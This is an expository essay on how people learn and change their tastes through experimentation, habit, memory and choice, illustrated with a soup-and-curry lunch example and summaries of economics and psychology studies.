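Bose and colleagues, by contrast, prove that their decision maker's beliefs converge to the truth at an exponential rate. One of their examples is a person who gets urges to eat fatty food and doesn't know whether giving in makes later urges more likely. The urges come whether or not she gives in, so she keeps receiving data. In their model, she also goes back to experimenting whenever she has done little enough of it, which keeps the data informative. Similarly, a free spoonful of curry with every soup at the counter would let a customer who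 had given up curry keep learning about it, and her estimate would climb back above one half.

So one assumption that matters is whether the agent gets information only from the option she takes, and another is how much she gives up to try it. *Preference Discovery* criticises several earlier models for assuming that agents give up effectively nothing to learn. If a customer could judge a curry from one grain of rice, she would have no reason to leave any dish untried. But if she has to eat a whole lunch of a dish to judge it, trying it has to be worth that lunch.

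How much a customer values future lunches also affects how long she should keep experimenting. If she cared only about her average enjoyment over endless lunches, she could order curry on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever had happened before. She would keep trying it forever and so learn its true rate, but would spend only 1% of her first 10,000 lunches on these trials. If she discounts the future, the early trials count for more than the distant lunches they would improve, and the enjoyment she gives up on them is no longer negligible.

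All this assumes that a customer learns how much she likes a dish by eating it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, show that this can fail when goods come in bundles. In their model, a consumer estimates how much she likes each good from her enjoyment of whole bundles, as in a regression. Suppose curry is worth 6 to her and rice 2, but she thinks each is worth 4. She expects a plate with one portion of each to give her 8, and on average it does, so she has no reason to revise either estimate, however many plates she eats. A plate of curry without rice would give her a reason, because she would get 6 instead of the 4 she expected.

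In this model, a seller who knows the consumer's errors can keep her from correcting them by offering bundles in which the errors cancel out. A seller who doesn't know them can still slow her learning by offering the combinations she has already had most often. Breaking up those combinations speeds her learning. Complete learning therefore requires experiences that differ in the right ways, not just more experience.

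### What an experiment gives away

Patience can lead someone to reverse a choice without any noise or change of taste. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) describes Alice, a commuter who knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, which has just come to her city. She thinks she would probably prefer the bus. One morning she takes the bus to work, believing it is her last day before she starts a new job she will walk to. During the day, she learns that she will stay for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home.

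For example, suppose the bus is worth 5 to her and Uber is worth either 8 or 0 with equal probability, or 4 on average. If she will never face the choice again, she should take the bus. Now suppose she will make one more trip, whose value she weights at 0.9. Taking the bus both times is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. If she takes Uber now, she will know which she prefers and can choose the better one next time, so this is worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = 9.85. She should therefore take Uber now, although she expects to enjoy it less than the bus.

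An observer who looked only at Alice's receipts would see her preference reverse within a day. In Cooke's model, someone who knew her own tastes would never reverse in this way, because tomorrow's options would not affect which ride she enjoyed more today. The reversal shows that Alice is uncertain about her tastes, and Cooke shows that an observer can learn more about that uncertainty from how she values keeping her options open. If Alice takes the bus today, she loses nothing by committing to the bus tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass, but if she tries Uber today, she would rather wait before committing.

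To apply this to real receipts, the observer has to know what Alice expected about future trips, which receipts don't record. Cooke also assumes that today's ride affects tomorrow's choice only through what Alice learns from it. But a commuter who enjoys variety might take an Uber today so that the bus feels less tedious tomorrow, even if she knows exactly how much she likes both.

### Ten imaginary fruits

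Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig tested how far people get in learning their tastes by trying things. Real tastes are hard to observe, so in *Preference Discovery* they gave 646 people online artificial ones. Participants spent a budget of three or six units per round on bread and ten fictional fruits, for ten or twenty rounds. Every unit cost the same. Bread was always available and earned 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, different for each person, and was available in a quarter or a half of rounds on average.

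Participants first saw a starting guess for each fruit, which was the true value plus or minus a random number of up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Once someone bought one unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. Participants therefore only had to decide which fruits to try and did not have to work out values from noisy experiences.

| | Ten rounds | Twenty rounds |
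|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit that was better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Candidates for lasting loss, broad definition | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Candidates for lasting loss, strict definition | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| Points in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

A person is a candidate for lasting loss if she had no further reason to explore but had missed at least one fruit better than bread. The broad definition treats her as shortsighted, so she had no further reason once she had tried every fruit with a guessed value above 65. Under the strict definition, she must also have tried every fruit with a lower guess that could have been worth tasting for the sake of later rounds. Delaney and colleagues think their participants were closer to shortsighted, which would make the broad definition's estimate of about a third the better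 one.

Availability explains only a small part of the gaps in people's knowledge. Over twenty rounds, 85.3% of participants had the chance to buy every fruit, but only about half did. People with larger budgets, who had more to gain from a good discovery, were more likely to try everything. So were people with longer to play, although they did not explore more in the first round, which good planners would have done. Participants were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was rare, if its guessed value was low, or if the alternatives were attractive.

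Participants' choices became steadier as they sampled less. After five rounds to establish a pattern, they contradicted their earlier choices less and less often. In the twenty-round groups, 74.9% tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Delaney and colleagues conclude that economists should not take stable choices as a sign that people know their preferences, because people may simply have stopped trying things, as Ines did.

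The experiment does not show whether real people would stop exploring for good, because exploring becomes less valuable as the game nears its end. For example, a participant with a budget of three might see a guess of 45 for a fruit that is available half the time, and know that guesses are off by at most 25. If she also knows the range of true values, she can work out that the fruit's value lies between 50 and 70, with an average of 60. Tasting it would earn her 5 points less than bread on average. If it turned out to be better than bread, buying it whenever it was available would gain her an average of about 1.1 points per remaining round, with bread as the alternative. So she should taste it only if at least five rounds remain afterwards. Stopping near the end makes sense even for someone who would have tried everything in a longer game. Delaney and colleagues reply that learning levelled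 off before the end, which supports their case but does not show what would happen over a lifetime.

The losses were also fairly small. Participants in the twenty-round groups earned over 95% of the possible points in the last round, and undiscovered fruits cannot explain all of the shortfall. In about a fifth of all choices in the experiment, people bought a fruit or bread when they already knew that another option was worth more. But the true values were deliberately set within a narrow range, and people could taste a fruit for the price of one unit. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses for houses, jobs and partners, where even a single trial is a serious commitment.

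### The cat and the stove

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot stove again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot-stove effect after this observation in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they stop collecting information about the options they avoid. A customer who overrates a dish keeps ordering it and discovers her mistake, but if she underrates it, she doesn't order it and so doesn't find out. Denrell and March use this effect to explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which is usually attributed to their character or culture.

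The two-dish example shows this effect. All customers start with an estimate of 50% for curry. The third of customers who keep eating it move towards the correct figure of 60%. The others stop with an estimate below 50%, and for most of them it is 33%, because they stopped after one bad plate. In the long run, the average estimate across all customers is about 45%, so experience has moved the group further from the correct figure than where it started.

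Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes people choose an option less often, rather than give it up. Suppose customers judge curry by the share of their curries that were good, and eat one more if their first is bad but three more if it is good. The average share is 0.6/2 = 30% for those whose first curry was bad and (1 + 1.8)/4 = 70% for those whose first was good. Since 40% of customers are in the first group, the overall average is 54%, again below the true 60%. The average is too low because a bad first curry makes up half of a customer's evidence, while a good one makes up only a quarter.

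Delaney and colleagues found what looks like the same bias. Participants' guesses were right on average at the start, but by the end they were too low by 2.9 points per good in the ten-round groups and 2.0 in the twenty-round groups. For fruits that people in the twenty-round groups had not tried by the last round, the average guess was 15.3 points too low.

However, these figures compare true values with the raw guesses on the screen, which may not be what participants believed. The guesses could be anywhere from 1 to 129, though every fruit was worth between 50 and 80. A Bayesian who knew this would adjust extreme guesses towards the middle. In the example above, she would read a guess of 45 as an estimate of 60. With the larger errors, she would know that a fruit with a guess of 1 must be worth exactly 50. Her estimates of untried fruits would be right on average, even though she chose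 which ones to leave untried, because she made that choice using guesses she had already corrected. The measured pessimism therefore shows that people left fruits with unluckily low guesses untried, but it is weaker evidence that they underestimated those fruits.

The same reasoning applies to the lunch counter. The customers are Bayesians, but they underrate curry on average because this curry is better than the average dish in their prior. If it pleased people only 20% of the time, 80% of customers would stop after one bad plate with an estimate of 33%, which is too high. Averaged over all the success rates in the uniform prior, the errors cancel out, because a Bayesian who could foresee that her estimate would fall would already have lowered it. But a customer who underrates a good curry misses out on it, while overrating a bad curry does no harm to someone who is eating soup anyway.

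### When the curry keeps changing

So far, we have assumed that curry's success rate is fixed, so settling is reasonable once a customer knows enough. If an option's quality can change while nobody is choosing it, theorists call the problem a restless bandit. Bose and colleagues note that index rules like Gittins's do not in general give the best policy for such problems.

Suppose soup still pleases the customer half the time, but curry goes through good spells, when it always pleases her, and bad spells, when it never does. Each night, there is a 10% chance that the current spell ends and the other kind begins. She knows all this, but can find out which spell curry is in only by ordering it. If she has curry every day, she enjoys half her lunches, the same as with soup.

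She can do better by mixing the two. When curry is good, she should order it again, because it will still be good the next day with probability 0.9. After a bad curry, she should switch to soup for a while. The probability that curry is good k days after a bad plate is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which rises towards one half but never reaches it. A customer who looked only one meal ahead would therefore never go back, but one who cares about her average enjoyment should, because if the curry is good again, she can expect ten good curries in a row, counting that one.

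If she goes back to curry after k days, each round of waiting and testing lasts k + 10g days on average, where g is the probability that the test succeeds. In that time, she can expect (k − 1)/2 good soups and 10g good curries. The share of lunches she enjoys is highest, at 64%, when k = 5, so that she has soup for four days and tries curry on the fifth.

Her receipts would show runs of curry, then four soups, then a single curry or another run, for as long as she kept coming. Her tastes and her rule never change, though an observer might attribute the pattern to noise, boredom or unstable tastes. If she settled on either dish for good, she would enjoy only half her lunches.

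## How choosing changes what is preferred

A customer who retries an unreliable curry every few days is gathering information while her tastes stay the same. But eating a dish can also change how much a person likes it. If a customer avoids curry in January and loves it by June, we can't tell from her receipts whether her taste changed or she learned that the curry is good.

It would help to have her predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much she will enjoy each curry before she eats it, and report afterwards how much she did.

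| | | 1st curry | 10th curry | 30th curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds out | predicted | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| | enjoyed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| She comes to like it | predicted | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| | enjoyed | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Learning would raise her predictions to match how much she has enjoyed the food since the first plate, whereas a change in taste would raise the enjoyment itself.

Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, models learning and habit formation separately. When people learn, they start with an error about how good an option is, and the error shrinks as they spend more time on that option. When they form habits, each past choice of an option adds to its value. People may overestimate or underestimate a dish at first, so learning leads some to like it less and others to like it more, while habit only increases their liking for what they have been eating. If a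 food counter gave curry to randomly chosen customers whose expectations were right on average, a rise in their average liking would suggest that their tastes had changed.

The hard case is a customer who says she tasted only heat at first and began to notice the cardamom and lime after some weeks. Her enjoyment rose, so according to the table her taste changed, but she would say she discovered flavours that had been in the curry all along. The answer depends on whether we describe the outcome she values as a plate of curry, which she knew after one lunch and now values more, or as a combination of flavours, which she didn't know until she could pick them out. One reasonable test is whether information alone could have produced the change. She learned something if she would have enjoyed the January plate as soon as the cook told her what to look for, but her taste changed if she had to eat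 thirty plates before the heat stopped hurting.

### The effect of a single choice

Eating curry thirty times can change someone's tastes. Many psychologists have made the bolder claim that choosing curry over soup once, even without eating it, makes a person like it more. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 with a design now called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one, a pattern known as spreading.

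According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a close choice is uncomfortable because the rejected option has good points and the chosen one has bad points, and people reduce the discomfort by revising their opinions of both. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds instead that people infer what they like partly from what they do. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) illustrates this with a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that she was in a rush that day, so she assumes that she had a good reason and concludes that she likes it.

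Researchers replicated Brehm's result for half a century. In 2010, Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings of the chosen and rejected items would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like, and a choice gives further evidence of which item they liked better all along.

For example, a customer rates soup and curry at 7 each. In fact she likes one of them at 8 and the other at 6, and we don't know which. She picks the one she likes better with probability 0.8, and her second ratings are correct. With probability 0.8, the chosen dish rises from 7 to 8 and the rejected dish falls from 7 to 6, which gives a spread of 2. With probability 0.2, she picks the dish she likes less and the spread is −2. The expected spread is

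0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points,

although her preferences never changed. If she had tossed a coin instead of choosing, the expected spread would be zero, because the toss would reveal nothing about what she likes.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The children chose between two items they had liked equally, and then between the rejected item and a third they had also liked equally. Only 37% took the rejected item, compared with 53% in a control group that had made no first choice. The 37% is not evidence that rejecting an item makes a child like it less, because children whose preferences never changed would produce about the same result. If the items are an apple, a banana and a cherry, there are six possible rankings, and a child who picks the apple over the banana probably has one of the three that put the apple higher.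 Two of those three also put the cherry above the banana, so children with unchanged preferences would take the banana only about a third of the time.

The artefact also produces the details that dissonance theory predicts. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated ratings spread noticeably after close choices and hardly at all after easy ones, because an easy choice reveals little that the first ratings had not already shown. Psychologists had taken this difference as a sign of dissonance. The same problem affects a well-known free-choice study of patients with amnesia.

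Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that fixed preferences always produce positive spreading under a few mild assumptions. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved this for items with equal initial ratings, but showed that the proof fails when the ratings differ. If a customer rates curry at 9 and soup at 5 but really likes them at 8 and 6, she will probably choose curry, and the gap will shrink from 4 points to 2 when she rates them again. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that decades of consistently positive results remain informative, since the artefact alone should sometimes have produced negative ones. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers mostly studied close choices, for which the artefact tends to be positive, and may have left negative results unpublished.

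### Experiments that avoid the artefact

One remedy is to have some participants choose only after both ratings. Their choices reveal as much about their preferences as other participants' choices do, but cannot have caused any earlier change in ratings. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings and half afterwards. Rankings spread even among students who had not yet chosen, which confirmed the artefact. Izuma and Murayama report that this first study found no additional spreading from the choice itself. A second study, which made the choice more important, found a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

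Another remedy is to make people believe they have chosen when they haven't. Sharot (2010) told participants they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those that a computer had openly picked for them. In a similar study by Johansson (2013), people chose one face from each pair, and the experimenters misled them about which face they had chosen. When they saw the same pairs again, they more often picked the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive.

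To combine such studies, researchers express each effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores in two groups follow bell curves and d is 0.4, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 61% of the time.

| Studies combined | Number | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, which did not correct for the artefact | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
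| Izuma and Murayama, corrected designs | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected designs | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

Choosing seems to change how people rate things, though the traditional design exaggerated the effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) reports the largest set of corrected studies, with 2,191 participants, and finds no evidence that publication bias explained the result.

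Most of this evidence consists of ratings, often of imaginary options such as hypothetical holidays. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether a choice affects later choices for real money. They gave participants eight pairs of lotteries in which one lottery was plainly better. For example, lottery *a* paid £4.20 with probability 40% and £1.40 otherwise. One group chose between *a* and a copy with a 35% chance of the higher prize, so they almost always took *a*. The other group saw a copy with a 45% chance, so they almost always rejected *a*. Everyone then chose between *a* and a new lottery *b*, which paid £3.50 with probability 46% and £1.60 otherwise. By assigning the groups at random, the experimenters controlled who had already chosen *a* and who had rejected it, without deceiving anyone.

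The experimenters analysed 586 people, after excluding those who had ever taken a plainly worse lottery. In eight later choices, people who had chosen the *a* lotteries took them again 6.05 times on average, people who had rejected them took them 6.02 times, and people who had never seen them before took them 6.06 times. The groups differed no more when the later choice was hard. The experimenters had aimed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, but ended up with slightly fewer people than this required.

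This result is consistent with the meta-analysis. People don't feel torn about rejecting a plainly worse lottery, so dissonance theory predicts no change in preference. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that choices with real trade-offs need a separate test. The result does count against the stronger idea that merely choosing something makes people want it again. I expect a customer who agonises between soup and curry to be a little more pleased with her choice afterwards, but the evidence doesn't show that this will lead her to order it again tomorrow.

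### Habits that build on themselves

Eating a dish is a stronger influence than merely choosing it, and it can accumulate. Economists represent this with a stock of past consumption, S, which fades by a fraction δ each period and grows with current consumption, c:

S′ = (1 − δ)S + c.

The customer's utility depends on both c and S. Say that c is the number of curries she eats in a week, with fractions for smaller portions, and that her utility from them is

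u(c, S) = (a + bS)c − c²/2.

Another bite of curry is worth a + bS − c to her, so she eats until this reaches zero, at c = a + bS. If b is positive, past curries increase her appetite for more. In 1970, Robert Pollak studied consumers like her, whose tastes depend on what they consumed before but who ignore how today's consumption affects tomorrow's tastes.

If half of the stock fades each week (δ = 0.5), with a = 1 and b = 0.25, a newcomer with no stock eats one curry in her first week. This raises S to 1, so she eats 1.25 in her second week. Her consumption keeps rising toward c = 2, where S = 4 and the curry she eats exactly replaces the stock that fades. Each week, her distance from this level is multiplied by 1 − δ + b, here 0.75. If she starts above the level, she comes down to it. With b between 0 and δ, her habit therefore settles at the same level wherever she starts.

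The result is very different when habit is stronger than fading. Let a = −1 and b = 0.75, and suppose she can eat between zero and five curries a week. She now dislikes curry until she is used to it. The level S = 4 and c = 2 still sustains itself, but any deviation from it grows by 25% each week. Within three months, a customer who starts at S = 4.4 is eating five curries a week, while one who starts at S = 3.6 has stopped eating them.

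One free curry could change where the second customer ends up. At S = 3.6 she would normally eat 1.7 curries that week, leaving her with a stock of 3.5. With one more, her stock rises to 4.5, and she too ends up eating curry every day. This is path dependence, meaning that where a process ends depends on its early steps. Going without curry can also change the outcome. A customer who eats curry daily has a stock of 10. After a week's holiday without it, her stock is 5 and she goes back to her daily habit, but after two weeks it is 2.5 and she gives curry up.

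Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy added foresight in their theory of rational addiction (1988). Their consumer knows that consuming today will affect how much she wants and enjoys the good later, including any harm from the accumulated stock. In their theory, too, an unstable level can separate people who end up abstaining from people who become heavy users. Researchers can test for foresight, because a smoker who expects cigarettes to become more expensive next year has a reason to cut down now. Whether this counts as a change of taste depends partly on how one describes it, since George Stigler and Becker would point out that the function u(c, S) never changes.

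### When long-run choices fit one ordering

Even if a customer's tastes depend on past consumption, her choices may settle into a pattern that a single preference ordering can represent. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked in 1971 when this happens, and Peter Hammond took the question further in 1976. In the simplest case, her tastes depend only on what she ate yesterday. With two dishes and no ties, there are four possibilities.

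| After soup she picks | After curry she picks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| soup | soup | soup every day |
| curry | curry | curry every day |
| soup | curry | whichever she had first |
| curry | soup | soup and curry alternate |

We can say that she prefers one dish to the other in the long run only in the top two rows. In the third row, the answer depends on her history, and in the fourth, her choices never settle.

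With more dishes, two conditions are enough for a single ordering. Each pair of dishes must lead to the same long-run winner from either starting point, and the winners must not form a circle, such as soup beating curry, curry beating salad and salad beating soup. We can then rank the dishes by which beats which. If yesterday's dish was not the highest-ranked one on the menu, she prefers the top dish to a repeat, so she switches. The dish she switches to must rank above yesterday's, because otherwise yesterday's dish would have won that pair. She therefore moves up the ranking until she reaches the top dish, and stays there.

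The strong curry habit fails the first condition because the same customer can end up choosing curry every day or never. An observer who began watching her after the habit formed would see perfectly consistent choices and might infer a preference ordering, but that ordering would not predict what she would have chosen after a different first month.

### Tokens in an urn

Early choices can happen by chance and still affect later ones. A simple model of this is a Pólya urn, which here starts with one soup token and one curry token. Each day, a customer draws a token at random, eats that dish, and returns the token along with another of the same kind. If the first draw is soup, the chance of soup the next day is 2/3. If the first two are soup, it is 3/4.

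The share of soup tokens always converges. If s of the N tokens are soup, the expected share after the next draw is (s + s/N)/(N + 1), which equals s/N, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. Each new token also matters less than the last, because the urn keeps getting fuller. But nothing determines in advance where the share will settle. After twenty meals, any particular sequence with k soups has probability

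k!(20 − k)!/21!,

whatever the order of the meals. There are 20!/(k!(20 − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k soups in total is 1/21 for every k from 0 to 20. Twenty soups are as likely as ten. If the customer had tossed a fair coin each day, ten soups would have had a probability of about 18%, and twenty soups less than one in a million.

Receipts can't show whether early accidents created the customers' tendencies, as they did at the first counter, or whether the tendencies were there from the start. Imagine another counter where each customer arrives with a fixed probability p of taking soup, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ over all values of p is also k!(20 − k)!/21!, so every sequence is as likely as at the first counter. Comparing visits at different gaps doesn't help either, since any two visits match with probability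 2/3 at both counters.

The owner could tell the counters apart with an experiment that serves only soup in the first week. Each urn would then hold six soup tokens and one curry token, so customers with urns would choose soup the following Monday with probability 6/7, or about 86%. Customers with fixed probabilities would still choose soup half the time on average. Experiments that give people random price anchors to see whether their valuations converge use the same idea.

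The even spread of outcomes depends on exactly proportional reinforcement. Suppose a customer has 80 soup tokens and 20 curry tokens, and consider three rules for how the tokens affect her choice.

| Chance of each dish is proportional to | Chance of soup today | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of its tokens | 67% | shares even out |
| its tokens | 80% | share settles anywhere |
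| the square of its tokens | 94% | one dish takes over |

When soup is in the lead, the square-root rule makes the customer's chance of ordering it lower than its current share, so the share tends to fall towards one half. The square rule makes that chance higher than the share, so soup pulls further ahead until she stops ordering the other dish altogether. If she starts with one token of each kind, she has about a 54% chance of only ever ordering the dish she had first.

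### Trapped by habit

In the urn, every past meal counts equally, but people presumably remember last week's lunches better than last year's. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *By Force of Habit*, simulated an agent whose past choices fade. Their motivating example is also where to have lunch. Each option has a basic utility, and every time the agent picks it, its utility gets a boost that shrinks with time. In each period, the agent considers one alternative and switches with probability

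1/(1 + e^(β(U_current − U_alternative))),

where β measures how closely it follows utility. To isolate the effect of habit, Moran and colleagues made all the options equally good at the start.

Whether the agent settles on one option for good depends on how fast the boosts fade. If their total stays finite, the agent may keep to one option for a very long time but eventually leaves. If they fade slowly enough, it has a positive chance of never leaving. The borderline case is a boost of C/(1 + t) after t days. With a basic utility of 1, the boosts after t days in a row add up to roughly C times the logarithm of t, so the chance of leaving on day t is roughly 1/t^(βC). When βC is 2, these chances shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which is fast enough that the agent may stay forever, but when βC is 1 or less, they shrink so slowly that it eventually leaves.

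A trapped agent can leave many options untried. An agent is more easily trapped when it considers only alternatives close to its current choice, because it keeps returning to the same few options. Its choices do not form a stationary process, because the agent takes longer to change its mind as the simulation runs.

Ines never went back to curry after one burned plate only because she lacked information. More information would not make the agent in this model switch, because its usual option really has become worth more to it. The agent has not clearly lost anything, since the options were equally good to begin with. Moran and colleagues leave the case of unequal options to later work, and they offer only anecdotal evidence that people behave this way when choosing lunch.

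It may not matter to a person whether the trap is permanent if it lasts longer than their lifetime. Bouchaud analysed an earlier model of loyalty between buyers and sellers at the Marseilles fish market, in which boosts fade by a fixed proportion each day. He argued that loyalty in this model is never permanent. But when habit is strong, the typical time before a buyer with two options switches is about e^(2βκq/(1−q)) days, where κ is the strength of a boost and q is the share of it that survives each day. With βκ = 3, this is about 400 days if half of the boost survives each day and over 60 million days if three quarters does.

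### Getting tired of soup

Past meals can also make a dish less attractive. Moran and colleagues note that if the boosts in their model are negative, the agent's preference for its past choices weakens and it explores all the options, unless the best one is too much better than the rest.

For example, soup is worth 6 to a customer and curry 5, but either dish is worth 2 less if she had it the day before. After soup, soup is worth 4, so she takes curry. After curry, curry is worth 3, so she takes soup. She keeps alternating, although she always prefers soup to curry if she had neither the day before. If repetition lowered a dish's value by only 0.5, she would have soup every day. She alternates only if repetition lowers a dish's value by more than the difference between the two dishes, so satiation varies choices most when the options are nearly equally good.

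Satiation and a wish for variety are slightly different motives. A customer who is tired of soup would be happy to skip lunch, while one who wants variety would enjoy the change itself.

Habit and satiation can affect the same person over different periods. Someone may not want curry two days in a row and still grow fonder of it over a year. Her receipts would then show few curries on consecutive days, while curry's share of her lunches slowly rose. If an experimenter asked how much she liked curry, her answer would also depend on when she last ate it. The day after a curry, she would seem to like it less than she usually does. After six months without one, the satiation would have worn off, but so might some of the habit.

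## How memory changes the decision

Six months after her last curry, a customer may have lost the habit of eating it but still remember it well. Her memories can affect her next order in three ways. They can be evidence, so that a run of good curries leads her to expect another. They can be a standard of comparison, so that £7 seems cheap for lunch after years of paying £12. And they can give her a reason to repeat or vary her choice, as when she orders curry because she had soup yesterday.

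### Old meals as evidence

Suppose she estimates how often curry pleases her by averaging all the curries she remembers. Each one counts equally, so after n curries the next can move her estimate by at most 1/(n + 1), and the estimate settles. But if old meals fade from memory, it may never settle. A common way to represent this is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where Q is her estimate, r is the latest outcome (1 if the curry pleased her and 0 if not) and α is the weight of the latest meal. With α = 0.1, a curry from twenty plates ago has about 12% of the weight of the latest one.

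Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The variance of an equally weighted average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero. With fading memory, the new estimate is (1 − α)Q + αr. Its variance is (1 − α)²V + α²σ², where V is the variance of the old estimate, because the latest outcome is independent of the earlier ones. In the long run, updating leaves the variance unchanged, so

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives V = ασ²/(2 − α).

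With α = 0.1, this is σ²/19. However many curries she has eaten, her estimate is only as precise as an average of nineteen.

This can keep her ranking of the dishes from settling. Suppose curry pleases her 60% of the time and soup 50%. A colleague with the same tastes always takes the other dish and tells her how it was, so she learns about both every day. The variances of single outcomes are 0.24 for curry and 0.25 for soup, so the difference between her two estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.49/19), or about 0.16, around a true difference of 0.1. If we approximate its distribution by a bell curve, she ranks soup above curry on about 27% of days, however long she keeps coming. If she weighted all past outcomes equally, the figure would fall to about 8% after 100 days and 1% after 250.

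If she orders whichever dish has the higher estimate, she will have curry on about 73% of days in the long run. The days she orders soup will cluster together, because her estimates change little overnight. Her choices on neighbouring days will match more often than her choices a month apart, even though neither her tastes nor the dishes have changed.

Fading memory has an advantage when the dishes do change. Suppose she has learned about curry for 200 days when a new cook arrives and she begins to enjoy it only 30% of the time. Her equally weighted average would take about 100 more days to fall from 60% to 50%, while the fading estimate would on average fall below 50% in four days. Fading memory can also help her get past a bad first impression. If she learned only from the dishes she ate, her estimate for curry would not change while she ate soup. But her estimate for soup would keep changing,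 and a long enough run of bad soups would send her back to curry.

In some models, recent results affect choices even when people know the odds. *RPS(1) preferences* (Perepelitsa, 2019) gives the example of people who rush to buy flood insurance after a historic flood and cancel it a few years later. In the paper's model, an agent's inclination to choose a lottery is the lottery's expected utility, plus the utility of its last payoff if the agent has just chosen it. The probability of choosing a lottery is its share of the total inclination across all lotteries.

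Suppose an agent whose utility equals the amount of money it receives chooses repeatedly between $100 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $200. Both options have an expected utility of 100. After taking the certain $100, the agent repeats its choice with probability 200/300, or 67%. After gambling, it repeats its choice with probability 100/200 if it won nothing and 300/400 if it won $200, an average of 62.5%. Over many rounds, it takes the certain $100 about 53% of the time. Its utility function is neutral towards risk, but an observer might conclude from these choices that it dislikes risk.

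Perepelitsa shows that if the agent instead averages payoffs over an unlimited past, it most often chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. It still chooses at random, so its individual choices keep varying.

Without memory, a preference based on evidence may not form. In the Iowa Gambling Test, people draw cards from several decks and usually come to prefer the advantageous ones. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, formed no preference for any deck, even with no delay between draws.

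### What counts as normal

Remembered prices can matter even when they say nothing about how good lunch will be. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people have no lasting internal scale for money. To judge an amount, they compare it with a sample of other amounts, some from the current situation and some from memory. They register only which is larger, and the subjective value of the amount is its relative rank,

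r = (R − 1)/(N − 1),

where R is its rank in a sample of N amounts, counting from the worst.

Suppose soup costs £6 and curry £8. A customer who recalls lunches at £3, £4, £10 and £12 has no remembered price between the two, so the prices seem close and she may as well take the curry. If she recalls £6.50, £7, £7.20 and £7.50, all four lie in between and curry seems much more expensive. Her choice could change from day to day even if the prices stored in her memory didn't. If curry is cheaper than 60% of those prices and she recalls five at random, it will be cheaper than most of the five on only 68% of days.

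The theory could also explain why an extra pound means less to people as amounts grow. Stewart and colleagues found many small credits and few large ones in a year of payments into accounts at a leading British bank. Going from £500 to £1,000 therefore overtakes fewer credits than going from nothing to £500, so £1,000 has less than twice the subjective value of £500. Small payments made up a larger share of payments out of accounts than of payments in. A loss therefore ranks higher among losses than a gain of the same size does among gains, which would explain why losses seem larger to people.

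This shows that the theory can produce familiar patterns, but so can other theories. Ungemach, Stewart and Reimers tested the theory more directly in *How Incidental Values From the Environment Affect Decisions* (2011). They offered 180 customers leaving a university supermarket a choice between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50, in return for their receipts. The estimated probability of choosing the riskier £1.50 lottery was 43% when none of the prices on a receipt lay between £0.50 and £1.50, and 73% when all of them did. Income and total spending did not predict the choice.

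People who buy different things may differ in other ways, so the researchers also assigned prices at random. They asked 200 university employees to judge products priced either between the two prizes or outside that range. Of those who saw prices between the prizes, 47% chose the riskier lottery, compared with 30% of the others.

*A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* (Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, 2025) points out a flaw in this experiment. The first group saw prices from £0.74 to £1.07 and the second saw prices from £0.19 to £3.80, so £1.50 was above every price the first group saw but well inside the second group's range. People might have responded to where £1.50 fell relative to the range rather than to its rank. Stewart's research group also withdrew its claim that a 2015 experiment supported the theory, after finding that its method could not reliably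 recover the quantities it was meant to estimate.

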